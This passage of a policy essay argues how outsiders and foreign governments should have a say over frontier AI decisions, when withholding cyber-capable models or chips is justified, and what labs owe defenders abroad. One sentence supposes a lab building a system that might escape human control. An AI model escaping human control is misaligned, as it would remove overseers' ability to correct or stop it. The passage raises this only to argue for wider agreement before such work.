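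Outsiders could have a veto, a vote, or a right to be heard and given reasons, but each has a drawback. If each country had a veto, a government that wanted a dangerous model could block every rule against it. If everyone affected by a decision could vote on it, nearly everyone could vote on nearly every decision. A right to a hearing and to reasons, as in Cohen and Sabel's standard of inclusion, avoids both problems, but a government can hold the hearing and then ignore what outsiders said.

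It seems better for the claim to grow stronger as the stakes rise. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took this approach in a 2007 ruling on logging and mining on the land of the Saramaka people of Suriname. The state had to consult the Saramaka early about any project there and tell them the risks. For large projects that would have a major impact, it also needed their consent.

Applied to AI, this would give the doctor a way to report that a filter is blocking her work, and a right to an answer. Her government would have a claim to be consulted before the United States adopted a rule that could cut off whole countries, or before a lab ran a test that could damage systems abroad. In an emergency, the consultation could come afterwards. By the same reasoning, a lab that planned to build something it thought might escape human control should need much wider agreement than its own government's.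 No procedure for obtaining such agreement exists. Because about 190 governments would rarely agree unanimously, a broad majority should be enough, but the lab should not decide alone.

### The security case for withholding models and chips

Sometimes the safest course is to keep a technology from people who have a good claim to it. A patient's claim to a drug is outweighed if the factory can't make it without poisoning the town. A clinic's claim to an AI model is also outweighed if the model would let any criminal gang shut down hospitals.

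But the clinic doesn't need that ability to sort its patients, so the danger justifies withholding the ability, not necessarily the model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would still release the model broadly, but would at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. This is a better restriction than the June order, which sorted people by nationality. It still matters who counts as trusted, and whether a hospital in Lagos can apply.

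A government that wants to override claims to access should be able to show that the danger is serious, that the people it excludes would add to that danger, and that no narrower measure would be enough. The June order looks weak on the second point. Every other model that Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, so restricting access to one model probably does little to protect potential victims.

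A government also needs more evidence the longer a restriction lasts. A fire officer may clear a building because she smells smoke, but she can't keep it shut for a year without finding a fire. Likewise, a credible report is enough for an order that lasts a few days, but a long-term order needs tested evidence and a review by somebody who didn't issue it.

Officials often reply that they can't publish the evidence without helping attackers. That is sometimes true, as it was in December, but a government can keep evidence from the public and still share it with some people outside the government. Britain confirmed that the cryptographic discovery was valid, which gave other countries some reason to believe it, though confirmation from a country without close intelligence ties to Washington would have been more convincing. Outsiders can also roughly check a government's motives without seeing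 secret evidence. If a government says that a system is too dangerous for foreign hospitals but lets its own advertising agencies use it, the restriction probably has a purpose other than safety.

The case for withholding chips is less direct. A chip can run a triage service or help to design a weapon, and inspecting it doesn't show which. A government can restrict a particular buyer based on evidence about that buyer, but a cap on a whole country restricts its clinics because of what somebody else there might do. The scale of smuggling into China is good evidence that some buyers pass chips on, and it supports checks on where chips end up. It supports a low cap only if such checks fail, and a government can't claim that they fail if it has never tried them.

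### Defenders abroad

Withholding a tool from attackers usually means withholding it from people who would use it for defence. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, with hospitals and water plants among the likely targets, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. If open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones, a restriction gives defenders a few months to prepare. That time is valuable if they can use it, but a hospital that can't get the best tools for finding its own security flaws may not fix them before attackers get comparable tools.

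Limits on research can have the same effect. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry and independent experts insist controls on AI encryption research would hurt national security. The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but somebody has to find a weakness before anyone can repair it, and an adversary who finds it first won't disclose it.

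A government or lab that withholds a defensive tool to keep everyone safe therefore owes something to the defenders who can't use it. It can often give them the tool's results instead. If a lab uses its restricted model to find a flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, and the software's maker fixes it, every hospital that installs the update is safer without needing access to the model. Shared infrastructure helps here because one repair can protect people in many countries.

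This works less well for software that only one country uses. The ministry of health in the clinic's country wrote its own patient database fifteen years ago, and no American lab will look for flaws in it unless somebody asks. A lab could offer to examine the code, but the ministry may not want a company that has to obey the US government to know its weaknesses. In that case the lab should let a few vetted engineers at the ministry use the model, under the same safeguards as its American partners. If the lab refuses, the ministry's engineers will have to search the code by hand.
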